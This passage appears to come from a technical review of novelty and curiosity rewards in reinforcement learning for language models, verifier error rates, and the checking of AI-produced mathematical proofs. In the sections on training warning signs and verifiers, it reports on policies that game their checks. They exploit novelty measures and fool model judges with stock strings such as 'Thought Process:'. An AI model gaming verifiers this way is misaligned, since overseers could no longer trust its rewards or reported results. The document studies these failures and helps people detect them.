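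By the last round, the explorers had also declined mildly in reasoning faithfulness, a measure of whether the reasoning in a response supports its final answer. The correctness gate cannot prevent this decline, because a right answer reached by irrelevant reasoning passes the gate and may well count as novel. The filter does not check faithfulness either, yet the students mostly avoided the decline, perhaps because the shortest correct solutions are less likely to include irrelevant steps.

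Even with the gate, a strong bonus increased the number of different wrong answers. In one-round runs, the explorer's 64 attempts at an AIME 2024 problem gave an average of 12.6 different final answers with λ = 0.5 and 23.6 with λ = 2, of which at most one can be right. The bonus rewards only unusual solutions that succeed, but the explorer trained on it also writes unusual solutions when it fails. The student trained from the λ = 2 explorer gave 7.9 different answers, fewer than the starting model's 8.9.

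### Why some direct bonuses helped

The result for the direct bonus conflicts with several positive results. The last column of the table below gives the change in average accuracy from the same algorithm without the bonus.

| Bonus | Starting model | Paid on | Limit | Placement | Weight over time | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (Dai and colleagues) | Qwen3-4B-Base | All outputs | A third of the task reward | Before | Removed late | +2.4 |
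| Coin-flip counts (Zhang, Li and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model | All outputs, filtered | Half of the task advantage | After | Declines | +1.7 |
| Embedding distance (Hu, Jia and colleagues) | Qwen3-1.7B, post-trained | Correct outputs | None, but it stayed between 0 and 1 | After | Constant | +4.0 |
| RND (Punjwani and Goldblum) | Qwen3-1.7B, post-trained | Correct outputs | None | Before | Constant | −0.5 |

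The design of the bonus explains part of the conflict. Punjwani and Goldblum found no gain from a direct bonus that was added before normalization and never declined, and Dai and colleagues also found no gain from a bonus of that kind. This negative result is good evidence against that design, but it does not cover a bonus that fades out or is added after normalization.

The result from Hu, Jia and colleagues is harder to reconcile, since they also used a gate, a constant weight and Qwen3-1.7B. The placement of the bonus may explain the difference, as may DAPO's replacement of uniform groups. Hu, Jia and colleagues designed their bonus for problems where every rollout is correct, and DAPO discards those groups if it filters by accuracy, as it normally does. Their novelty score also compares a solution with earlier solutions to the same problem, whereas the RND predictor learns from responses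 to all problems. Finally, they trained on about 768,000 rollouts, 40 times as many as Punjwani and Goldblum.

Response length separates the studies even more clearly. The three with positive results limited training responses to between about 3,000 and 4,100 tokens, while Punjwani and Goldblum allowed 32,768. With the bonus, the model trained by Hu, Jia and colleagues reached 31.7% on AIME 2024, compared with the 50.1% that Punjwani and Goldblum obtained from the same starting model with DAPO alone. A model that can write long responses can try several approaches within one attempt, so a bonus for novelty across attempts may add less. Averaging hidden states over tens of thousands of tokens may also reveal little about the solution method. The puzzle-to-mathematics study by Maniparambil and colleagues, which also used long responses, had mixed results.

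The starting model also matters. GRPO alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score from 9.2% to 48.2%, so early exploration could influence a lot of later learning. DAPO added only 2.2 points to the already distilled Qwen3-1.7B. The positive results from the two base models are therefore more relevant to RL without SFT than the negative result, but they come from single runs and small benchmarks.

The positive studies could also have missed the damage that Punjwani and Goldblum found. Dai and colleagues and Hu, Jia and colleagues measured accuracy only in mathematics, and Zhang, Li and colleagues only in mathematics and database queries. At least two of the three also trained without a drift penalty, which limits how far the model can move from its starting point. The most useful next experiment would train one base model with a direct bonus in both placements, each with and without a decline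 in the bonus, and test every version outside mathematics.

### Warning signs during training

The total reward can rise without the model getting better at the task, so a practitioner should record the task reward and the novelty bonus separately and compare both with accuracy on held-out problems. The table lists other measurements that can reveal problems early.

| Measurement | Warning sign | Likely problem |
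|---|---|---|
| Spread of the bonus and of the task reward within each group | The bonus supplies most of the spread | Normalization has made a small bonus dominant |
| Average advantage of correct rollouts | Many fall below zero | Training discourages familiar correct answers |
| Different final answers per problem | The number rises while accuracy does not | The policy produces new mistakes |
| Token entropy | It keeps fluctuating late in training | The bonus is too strong or declines too late |
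| Highest-bonus outputs, read by a person | Repetition, stray code, rare characters or unrelated text | The policy is exploiting the novelty measure |
| Tests of knowledge and instruction following | Scores fall below the starting model | Damage the task reward cannot detect |

The verifier's acceptance rate needs an independent check. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* shows that the same acceptance curve can fit three different histories of true correctness, so the curve alone can't show which one occurred. A sample of accepted outputs, including their reasoning, has to be graded without using the verifier. Part of that sample should come from the outputs with the highest novelty scores.

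A falling pass@k is also a warning, but the bonus may not be the cause. When Zhang, Li and colleagues continued an ordinary GRPO run with no novelty bonus from step 120 to step 260, average accuracy rose from 40.5% to 41.0% while average pass@k fell from 65.8% to 61.6%. Distinguishing the bonus's effects from those of ordinary RL requires a matching run without the bonus.

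## Rewarding what an agent learns about its environment

Most bonuses described so far score text that the model wrote itself. A language model that can search documents, run programs or operate a phone also gets responses from outside, such as a search result or an error message. A training program could reward such an agent for learning to predict those responses. Amayuelas and colleagues want to reserve the word "curiosity" for systems that work this way.

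Amayuelas and colleagues argue that current agents explore stochastically rather than curiously. They reason that a language model's weights are fixed after training, so the same context always produces the same distribution over next tokens. Raising the temperature, drawing more samples, searching through partial answers or retrieving a document can change how someone samples from that distribution or what context the model receives, but not what the model has learned about its environment.

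### Five conditions for curiosity

They illustrate the difference with an agent that studies a new material. A stochastic agent generates varied hypotheses, tests them in arbitrary order and adds the failures to its context. Unlike a curious agent, it doesn't estimate which experiment would teach it the most. Suppose one hypothesis predicts that the material expands when heated, another predicts that it shrinks, and both predict that it conducts electricity. If the agent gives each hypothesis a probability of 0.5, heating the material yields an information gain of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, because the result distinguishes between them. Testing conductivity yields none because both hypotheses predict the same result.

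The table lists the five conditions and, for each of the first four, a test that does not require access to the agent's internals. The original example covers only those four, and the last row extends it to the fifth.

| Condition | The agent studying a material | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the environment | It predicts the result of each possible experiment | Score the predictions against the results |
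| Update from interaction | It revises its hypotheses after each result | Check that its errors on unseen cases fall more than those of an agent that saw no results |
| Act to learn | It runs the experiment it expects to be most informative | Offer actions of similar value to the task, and check that it prefers the informative one only while the curiosity signal is on |
| Retain the improvement | It uses the revised hypotheses in later experiments | Check that accuracy survives clearing the context, but not clearing the stored state as well |
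| Choose what to investigate | It decides which material or property is worth studying | None proposed |

An agent that meets the first four conditions is curious about a question it was given. The fifth condition applies to open-ended research, where nobody supplies the question.

The perplexity bonus in Dai and colleagues' CDE fails the first condition because it measures how surprising the model's own text is. CDE's other bonus, disagreement among value heads, comes closer to meeting it because the heads predict a reward that depends on a verifier outside the model.

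### Objections and a practical defence

A model's predictions can improve during an episode without changing its weights, because each observation enters its context. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this in-context learning may meet the first two conditions. But the agent chooses actions to complete its task, not to improve its predictions, and it loses the improvement when the observations drop out of the context. They cite one attempt to train a policy to maximise the learning progress of a fixed in-context learner. The attempt worked only when the policy's actions did not change the environment.

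Another objection is that agents with tools already interact with an environment. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer et al., 2026) tested what agents do when that environment contains a complete solution to their task. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents found the solution in 79–81% of runs but used it in only 37–50% of cases. On AppWorld, a simulated set of phone apps, they saw documentation for a command that returns the solution in over 90% of attempts but used the command in fewer than 7%. Some agents may have avoided the command because using it looked like cheating. However, the settings that made agents most responsive to the solutions also gave the best scores on the unmodified benchmarks, so the test probably measures something more useful than a willingness to cheat.

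RL does change the weights, but Amayuelas and colleagues argue that it does so between episodes, too late to affect what the agent investigates next. This is a fair description of a deployed agent, but a less convincing criticism of novelty rewards during training, when the policy is not a fixed distribution. The video-game agents from which the field took its terms also learned over many games, so a whole training run could reasonably count as one long episode. Most novelty rewards for language models would still fail the first condition, because they do not involve predicting an environment.

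The practical argument for using the term more loosely is that varied output is useful whatever it is called. If a research agent proposes several different ideas, one may succeed where another fails. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that varied output can make agents more robust and widen a search, but they regard this as different from learning how an environment responds. They add that using the term precisely takes little effort, since authors need only state which conditions their system meets.

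The distinction between rewarding variety and rewarding learning about the environment matters more for some tasks than others. In a mathematics problem, the only outside feedback is the verifier's verdict, so there is little environment to learn about and a bonus for variety may be enough. But an agent working on unfamiliar software can keep trying different actions without learning how the software works.

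### Paying for thoughts that improve prediction

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, reward a base model for thinking before it predicts the next token of a document. The reward compares how probable the true next token x is with and without the thought:

r = ln p(x | earlier text, thought) − ln p̄(x | earlier text)

Suppose that in a document about the divisibility problem, the next token after "so the total is" is 40. If the model generates no thought first, it gives 40 a probability of 0.1. A thought that removes the overlap correctly might raise this to 0.6, for a reward of ln 6 = 1.79. A thought that subtracts the six only once might lower it to 0.02, for a reward of −1.61. The method needs no verifier because the document contains the answer.

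The probability without a thought, p̄, comes from a slowly moving average of recent versions of the model. A frozen copy would fall too far behind the model being trained, while using a fully up-to-date copy would shrink the reward towards zero and encourage degenerate strategies. For one randomly chosen position in each document, the program samples 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens, compares their rewards, and updates the model using only the thought tokens.

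Hatamizadeh and colleagues call this reward information gain, but the model makes no new observation between the two predictions, so the thought can only use information the model already has. The model predicts a fixed text that does not respond to its actions, so its predictions do not improve through interaction. The reward also stays positive on familiar material as long as thinking helps, whereas a curiosity reward should fade. One strength it shares with learning progress is that no thought can receive a positive reward on average if the next token is random and p̄ already reflects the odds.

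The table compares RLP with further next-token training. Both start from Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a true base model, and use the same reasoning-heavy text. Scores are averages over mathematics and science benchmarks.

| Further training | Text used | Average score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 34.2 |
| Next-token training, same amount of text | 170 million tokens | 35.0 |
| Next-token training, same computation | 6 billion tokens | 38.0 |
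| RLP | 170 million tokens | 43.4 |

RLP also did better than the method in *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), which rewards the model only when it predicts the next token correctly. With equal computation, RLP averaged 42.9% and the other method averaged 35.7%.

Ordinary post-training may also teach part of what a model gains from RLP. On an intermediate checkpoint of Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, RLP raised the average from 42.8% to 61.3%. After both versions went through SFT and RLVR, RLP's lead fell from 18.5 points to 2.8. Because that comparison includes SFT, it does not show whether RLP prepares a base model for RL without SFT. The results are also averages for single attempts, so they are not evidence of a wider range of solutions.

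The AutoDiscovery system comes closer to the older meaning of information gain. According to Amayuelas and colleagues, it records a language model's degree of belief in a hypothesis before and after an experiment on real data, and uses the change as the reward for its search.

### Exploration before any reward

In the classic experiments on latent learning, rats wandered through a maze without food. When the experimenters later added food, the rats' performance improved abruptly, which showed that they had already learned the layout. *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) looks for the same pattern in language models. In the first phase of training, every answer the model gives gets an advantage of 1, whether it is right or wrong, and training then continues with ordinary GRPO.

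All six models in the mathematics experiments were instruction-tuned, so none of these experiments used RL without SFT. The table shows the average accuracy of three of the models across six benchmarks.

| Starting model | Before training | Unrewarded phase only | GRPO only | Unrewarded phase, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 9.4 | 22.3 | 40.6 | 41.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 28.5 | 30.9 | 32.4 | 35.5 |
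| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 49.0 | 52.0 | 54.8 | 55.6 |

The final gains over GRPO alone ranged from 0.4 to 3.1 points across the six models. The smaller gains could be chance, because the averages include two very small benchmarks and Xiong and colleagues report the best average score for each model.

The analogy with the maze is also weak, because the rats learned the layout of a real place, while the model trains on its own answers and predicts nothing about an environment. It is not obvious why such training should help. In the earlier formula for how a method's score changes, Δzᵢ = η pᵢ (rᵢ − J), a constant reward of 1 makes J equal to 1 and every change zero. Any systematic effect must come from other parts of the algorithm. One candidate is that the algorithm divides each answer's update by its length. At the first update on each batch, this acts on average like a reward of 1/length, which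 favours shorter answers.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on school word problems rose from 23.0% to 64.4% in the unrewarded phase. A gain that large without any feedback suggests that the model could already solve many of these problems and learned to finish or present its answers better. Xiong and colleagues offer a proof that the phase improves performance, but most of that conclusion is already contained in the proof's assumption that the policy producing the answers favours better tokens more than the reference model does.

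### Theories tested by experiment

Levy, Colas and colleagues (2025), in *WorldLLM*, built a system that does predict its environment. The environment is a text game in which water makes a seed grow, a grown plant feeds a small herbivore and two grown plants feed a large one. The system has three parts:

- A language model predicts the next state of the game from the current state, an action and a list of hypotheses in plain English.
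- A second copy of the model proposes revised hypotheses. The program always keeps a revision that makes the observed events more probable, and sometimes keeps a worse one, which helps the search avoid getting stuck.
- A small neural network explores the game and earns a reward for finding events that the first model predicts badly.

The prediction improves through interaction because the explorer's discoveries lead to better hypotheses. WorldLLM therefore meets the first four conditions, as Amayuelas and colleagues point out, although people supplied the game and thus the question to investigate. The language model's weights never change, so all of its learning is in the written hypotheses. The part that receives the curiosity reward is not a language model.

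Levy and colleagues compared several rewards for the explorer over 400 rounds and eight random seeds. In the table, a score of 0 means the hypotheses did not improve the predictions, and 1 would mean perfect prediction throughout.

| How the explorer chooses actions | Growing a plant | Growing a large herbivore |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Reward for prediction error | 0.62 | 0.60 |
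| Reward for learning progress on each event | −0.07 | 0.08 |
| Reward for learning progress, averaged by type of event | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Hand-written policy that matches the test events | 0.81 | 0.74 |

Prediction error did better than learning progress, although in theory learning progress should be the better measure. In Bhaskara and Wang's grid experiment, too, learning progress from a single comparison was unreliable. Averaging it by type of event helped in this game. But prediction error had an unusual advantage here, because the more complex events have longer descriptions, which are harder for a language model to predict. The reward therefore led the explorer towards those events. The same reward could fail in an environment with a "noisy television", a source of random observations that remain unpredictable.

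The learned theories were also fragile. With hypotheses from the prediction-error explorer, the model placed the correct outcome of growing a plant among its top three predictions 74% of the time, and never without hypotheses. When Levy and colleagues changed the wording of the game's observations, that rate fell to zero. Fine-tuning the model on the same events gave perfect predictions in the original game and kept some accuracy after the change, including 67% for the large herbivore. Many of the written theories included specific examples that no longer matched the new wording, so they lost the advantage in transfer that written theories should have over fine-tuned weights.

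### Evidence from agents that use tools

A question such as "What is the nationality of the director of Film X?" requires two searches, because the second depends on what the first returns. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures pass@(k,T), a version of pass@k that lets the agent interact with the environment up to T times per attempt. With T = 0, this is ordinary pass@k.

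Both models started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which the paper calls the base model although it had already been through SFT. One was trained with further SFT on 200 expert search records, and the other was trained with GRPO on the same 200 questions. The table shows results on 100 test questions that each need two searches, the second depending on the result of the first.

| Training | pass@(1,5) | pass@(64,1) | pass@(64,5) |
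|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Further SFT | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| GRPO | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.81 |

GRPO slightly reduced success on a single attempt and raised it at 64 attempts, the reverse of the usual pattern in mathematics. Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL expanded what the agent can do. The evidence for this is weak, since after training the agent solved five new questions and no longer solved one. If training had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. The evidence for a difference between GRPO and SFT is stronger, since the GRPO agent solved nine questions that the SFT agent did not and missed only one that the SFT agent solved. SFT also cut the average number of different search sequences per question from 40 to 15, while GRPO raised it to 46.

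In a further run, Zhai and colleagues added 0.1 to the reward whenever an attempt retrieved a set of paragraphs that no other attempt in the batch had retrieved. Unlike most novelty bonuses for language models, this one depends on what the environment returns, but it involves no prediction. A memory conflict stopped the run at step 700 of 1,000, when it scored 0.78. The run without the bonus scored 0.78 at step 850 and 0.81 at the end, so the comparison shows neither a benefit nor harm from the bonus.

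*Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2026) changes how the agent samples, not the reward. Before each action, the agent writes a short strategy at a high temperature, then chooses the action at a lower one. After a failed attempt, the method sometimes prompts the agent with the old strategy to write a new one that avoids the old one's flaws. It also uses successful strategies to inspire others.

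One phone task shows why this can help. The agent has to open a menu to change a file's extension. With ordinary sampling, it tapped slightly different points around the filename and never opened the menu. With varied strategies, it tapped different controls, including the right one.

The agents started from post-trained models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives single-attempt success on unseen tasks, averaged over three training runs.

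| Environment | Before RL | GRPO | Strategy-Guided Exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 13.5 | 22.0 | 29.2 |
| Phone control | 16.7 | 21.9 | 36.7 |
| Household tasks | 42.6 | 46.0 | 60.8 |
| AppWorld | 47.8 | 49.3 | 66.6 |

The starting model solved 69% of the programming problems used for training at least once in 2,048 attempts. After Strategy-Guided Exploration, the agent solved 73% on a single attempt, compared with 64% for the best alternative. This is good evidence of new abilities on those problems, but the agent also saw its failed strategies and the errors they caused, which independent attempts don't allow.

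Szot and colleagues also tested an RND bonus, based on the design by Gao, Pan and colleagues, on the programming tasks. It did worse than GRPO without a bonus. The bonus measured novelty from the model's own hidden states and was given only after failures, so the result is evidence against rewarding unusual outputs but doesn't show whether a reward for learning about the environment would help. Strategy-Guided Exploration does not meet all five conditions for curiosity either, because the agent does not choose actions to improve a prediction. It also depends on a capable starting model, and success stayed close to zero with a 600-million-parameter model.

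### Systems that set their own problems

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model both proposes problems and solves them, and a Python interpreter checks the answers. Each problem comes from a program, an input and an output. For example, the program might count the whole numbers from 1 to n that are divisible by 3 or 5 but not both, with 99 as the input and 40 as the output. The solver may have to predict the output from the program and input, find an input for which the program returns 40, or write the program from examples of inputs and outputs.

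The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer earns 1 − p, where p is the solver's success rate over several attempts, but earns 0 if the solver always or never succeeds.

Ideally, the proposer would earn a reward for learning progress, which is how much the solver improves by training on a problem. Measuring this would require testing the solver before and after training on each problem, so the success rate serves as a substitute. For a policy with one right and one wrong option, the earlier formulas give an increase in p of about 2ηp²(1 − p)² per training step.

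| Success rate | Expected increase per step, as a multiple of η | Absolute Zero's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/8 | 0.024 | 0.875 |
| 1/2 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 7/8 | 0.024 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The immediate gain is largest for moderately difficult problems, because the solver needs both successes and failures to learn. Zhao and colleagues' reward is highest for the hardest problems that the solver still sometimes solves, although they describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. The reward equals the largest increase still possible in the success rate, so it measures room for improvement more than speed of improvement.

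Either measure can reward luck instead of learning. A program that prints a random number, like a noisy television, could keep the solver's success rate in the middle range forever. Zhao and colleagues run each proposed program twice and reject it if the outputs differ. A program that scrambles its input by fixed rules too complicated for the solver to follow would still pass. If such a program has eight possible outputs and the solver guesses at random eight times, the proposer earns about 0.53 on average even though the solver learns nothing.

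These experiments applied RL to base models without SFT, and they used no human-written problems apart from one trivial example program. Absolute Zero raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B from 40.2% to 50.4% on an average of coding and mathematics benchmarks. The best earlier model in the comparison, trained on 57,000 human-selected problems, scored 48.6%, but it started from the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B. Absolute Zero reached about 46.8% from that same model, so part of its lead came from starting with a model that had more training on code. It is still notable that a system that wrote its own problems matched Zeng and colleagues' model, which scored 46.3% after training on thousands of selected problems.

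Absolute Zero also comes closer to meeting the five conditions than most bonuses called "curiosity". When the solver works out a program's output, it predicts how its environment will respond to something the model itself proposed. Training improves those predictions and stores the improvement in the weights, and the proposer gets a higher reward for problems where improvement seems possible. Absolute Zero departs from the conditions mainly in timing, because the model learns across training steps and not within an episode. The model also has limited freedom to choose what to investigate, because people fixed the programming language and the three types of problem.

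## Checking whether an unconventional answer is correct

When a correctness gate controls the novelty bonus, the verifier's mistakes also misdirect the bonus. The verifier can reject a correct answer (a false negative), often because the answer comes in an unexpected form, or accept a wrong one (a false positive).

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) gives examples of a correct answer being rejected and an incorrect response being accepted, both from the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B. One problem asks for the probability that exactly four of seven islands have treasure, when each has it with probability 1/5. The reference answer is 448/15625. The model gave the equivalent decimal, 0.028672, but a rule that required a fraction rejected it. Another problem asks for the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, which is −50. The model copied the signs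 wrongly and left its answer box empty, but a language model judge accepted the response.

### How false rejections remove novelty

Suppose a policy has two correct ways to solve the island problem. It usually applies the binomial formula, which leads to a fraction. In 20% of its correct solutions, it works through the islands one at a time in decimals and often leaves the answer as a decimal. The verifier rejects 2% of the correct formula solutions and 40% of the correct island-by-island ones. Every accepted solution earns a reward of 1, and accepted island-by-island solutions earn a novelty bonus of 0.5. Correct island-by-island solutions therefore average 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.90, while correct formula solutions average 0.98 without a bonus.

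The table uses an idealised update that multiplies each method's probability by the exponential of its average reward and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Under this update, two methods with equal average rewards keep their relative shares, so any loss in the table comes from the verifier.

| Verifier | Novelty bonus | Average reward, formula | Average reward, island by island | Island-by-island share of correct solutions after ten updates |
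|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 20% |
| No errors | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 97% |
| Rejects 2% and 40% | None | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.6% |
| Rejects 2% and 40% | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 10% |

In the last row, the bonus only slows the decline of the unusual method, whose share is below 0.5% after 50 updates. The bonus would have to exceed about 0.63 for the method to break even. Someone watching the training logs would see accepted answers increase and novelty fall, and might conclude that the unusual method was less reliable.

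The policy may avoid this problem by learning what form of answer the verifier accepts. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes policies that learned to add an answer box because the verifier required one, and a policy that switched to Chinese because its verifier rejected English. Training could similarly preserve the island-by-island method by favouring solutions that end with a conversion to a fraction, provided the policy makes that conversion often enough for training to reinforce it.

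Another remedy is to send rejected answers to a second verifier. If it accepted three quarters of the wrongly rejected answers, the two verifiers together would accept 90% of the island-by-island solutions. The average reward for those solutions would rise to 1.35, well above the formula's. *TinyV* (2025) uses a small language model as the second verifier. According to Gupta and Joshi, it improved accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step take 6% longer, though its rate of false positives is unreported.

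### Measured error rates

Rule-based verifiers for mathematics mostly err by rejecting correct answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* compares a rule-based verifier with a language-model judge on 500 problems. The rule-based verifier rejected 52 correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. The judge rejected 81 correct answers and accepted 168 wrong ones. That is more than a third of the wrong answers, since some of the 500 were correct.

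*TinyV* examined about 226,000 responses that a rule-based verifier had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct. The main cause of these wrongful rejections was ordinary language in the response or the reference answer, which the verifier could not interpret. A verifier's settings also matter greatly. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, four configurations of widely used verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all of which were mathematically identical to the reference. One verifier in the audit also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or larger.

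Some evidence suggests that verifiers are most likely to reject correct answers of the kind a novelty reward is meant to find. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that rule-based verifiers produce more false negatives as the policy gets stronger. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier without reference answers that rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% to the easiest quarter. Neither result measures novelty, however, and the answers to hard problems may simply be harder to compare.

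Model-based verifiers can recognise more forms of an answer than rule-based ones. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared a rule-based program, Math-Verify, with 13 model-based verifiers on 168 cases, and trained models with each kind. A strong model-based verifier mattered most when the answers were difficult to check.

A policy can learn to fool these judges. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which single symbols, such as a colon, or stock openings, such as "Thought Process:", made judges accept empty answers. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted such answers 80.6% of the time and OpenAI's o1 accepted them 6.0% of the time. In one training run with a susceptible judge, 94% of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:". But the reward model AceMath-7B-RM erred in the other direction in one test, accepting only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejecting 39.2% of correct ones.

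Errors that the policy cannot predict do less damage. If a verifier accepts wrong answers at a rate ρ⁺ and rejects correct ones at a rate ρ⁻, whatever they look like, the average difference in reward between a correct and a wrong answer is

1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

With ρ⁺ = 0.1 and ρ⁻ = 0.2, the difference is 0.7, so learning is slower but still goes in the right direction. In one experiment, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% under correct rewards. In another experiment, on simple arithmetic, the verifier accepted any response containing "python", and accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%.

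The formula does not cover the island problem, where rejection depends on the method, or a policy with a novelty bonus that finds a phrase the judge always accepts. The bonus probably makes that discovery more likely, because it rewards the policy for trying unusual outputs. Gupta and Joshi name the models in these studies but mostly do not say whether training began from a base model. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.

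### What each kind of check certifies

| Check | What a pass certifies | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Answer matching | The final answer equals the reference | The reasoning, and whether the reference is right |
| Code tests | The program gives the expected results on the tested inputs | Other inputs, and how the program obtained the results |
| Model judge | A language model accepted the response | Whether the response is correct |
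| Expert review | Specialists followed the argument and found no error | Errors that they all missed |
| Formal proof | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether it states the intended problem, and whether the written argument is valid |

Answer matching gives full credit when two errors cancel out. For example, a rollout on the divisibility problem could count one multiple of 3 too many and one multiple of 5 too few and still reach 28 + 12 = 40. Answer matching also requires someone to know the answer in advance, so it can't check a result that is new to everyone.

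Tests with poor coverage can pass incorrect code. When researchers wrote 80 times as many tests for HumanEval, a set of programming problems, models' measured pass@k fell by up to 19.3–28.9%. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, an automated attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but passed the tests for 28.5% of sampled tasks. Tests written by a language model can instead reject correct code, and in one study 61.9% of them were defective in this way.

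Using several model judges is not much safer than using one, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report an estimate that nine leading judges are worth about two independent votes. Judges that grade each reasoning step can still reward style. When researchers rephrased the responses of a policy trained against one such judge, 43% of the policy's gain in reward disappeared.

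Expert review is the only check in the table that can cover the answer, the reasoning and the meaning of the problem together, but it is slow. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) describes attempts at ten research-level problems and acknowledges that correctness "is hard to establish without expert review". Experts can also disagree or overlook a mistake, so their approval is weaker evidence that a given step is correct than a mechanical check of that step.

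### What a formal proof leaves open

A formal proof is written in a language such as Lean, and a small program checks every step. The program accepts any valid proof, even one that uses a method no person would have tried.

But the program checks only the statement it is given. If someone translated the divisibility problem into Lean and left out "but not both", a valid proof would establish that the answer is 46. A statement can also be vacuously true, for example when its assumptions contradict each other. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that reported 4,833 issues in five formal benchmarks, including vacuous and unprovable statements. The audit confirmed 398 of these issues mechanically.

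Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show that a written argument can be wrong even if the formal proof is right. They took the true claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1 and wrote a false proof that factors it as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this product is −1, while the original expression is 1. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to translate the argument into Lean, but the model returned a valid proof using the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)². Lean accepted this proof, but that did not verify the argument the model was supposed to translate.

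They found a similar gap in a major result. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and published it with a formal version in Lean. One estimate in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest theorem in the Lean code uses m + 5, so it is weaker, and its proof uses a somewhat different calculation. Another estimate in the paper differs from its Lean counterpart in both content and proof.

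Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code reflects a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The Lean code could therefore prove the theorem even though the written proof, which people would read to understand it, still needs ordinary review.

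Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, a classic example of a problem that no computer program can always solve. Their result is about translating all possible texts, so a specialist may still be able to confirm that a particular statement has been translated correctly. A formal statement is usually much shorter than its proof, so it often makes sense to check the statement by hand and the proof by machine.

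Formalization also takes a lot of work. Epoch AI, which tests models on open mathematical problems, calls it "essentially an entirely separate project". A training program that required formal proofs would therefore reject some correct discoveries because the policy could not formalize them.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. They show that a model can produce unfamiliar arguments faster than people can check them, although they are not a test of novelty rewards. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and arranged the selected results in 372 families, each of which may include consequences or alternative proofs. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If a specialist needed one week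 per manuscript, reading all 722 would take about 14 years.

OpenAI said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was providing Lean versions of "many" of the proofs. Techno-Science puts the share at about 42% of the main results. If each family has one main result, about 156 families have a formal proof and 216 do not. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, citing Retraction Watch, reports that a company representative admitted that about half of the results appeared without full verification.

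Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which two others depended. OpenAI withdrew all three on 7 October. It also revised 14 others to repair proofs and clarify claims. Fakti.bg reports that OpenAI credited an internal audit with finding the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

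The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release. The share with errors is probably higher, because nobody has reviewed the whole collection. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. According to Infobae, he is mainly concerned about the majority without Lean proofs.

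The remaining work can take a long time, even for a prominent result. The release included a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), relaying a Financial Times report, says that in late November the proof had still not passed verification. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said the result had simplified his own work, but he did not know whether anyone understood the proof. If mathematicians build on it before anyone checks it, an error could spread to their results, as the sign error did to two dependent manuscripts.

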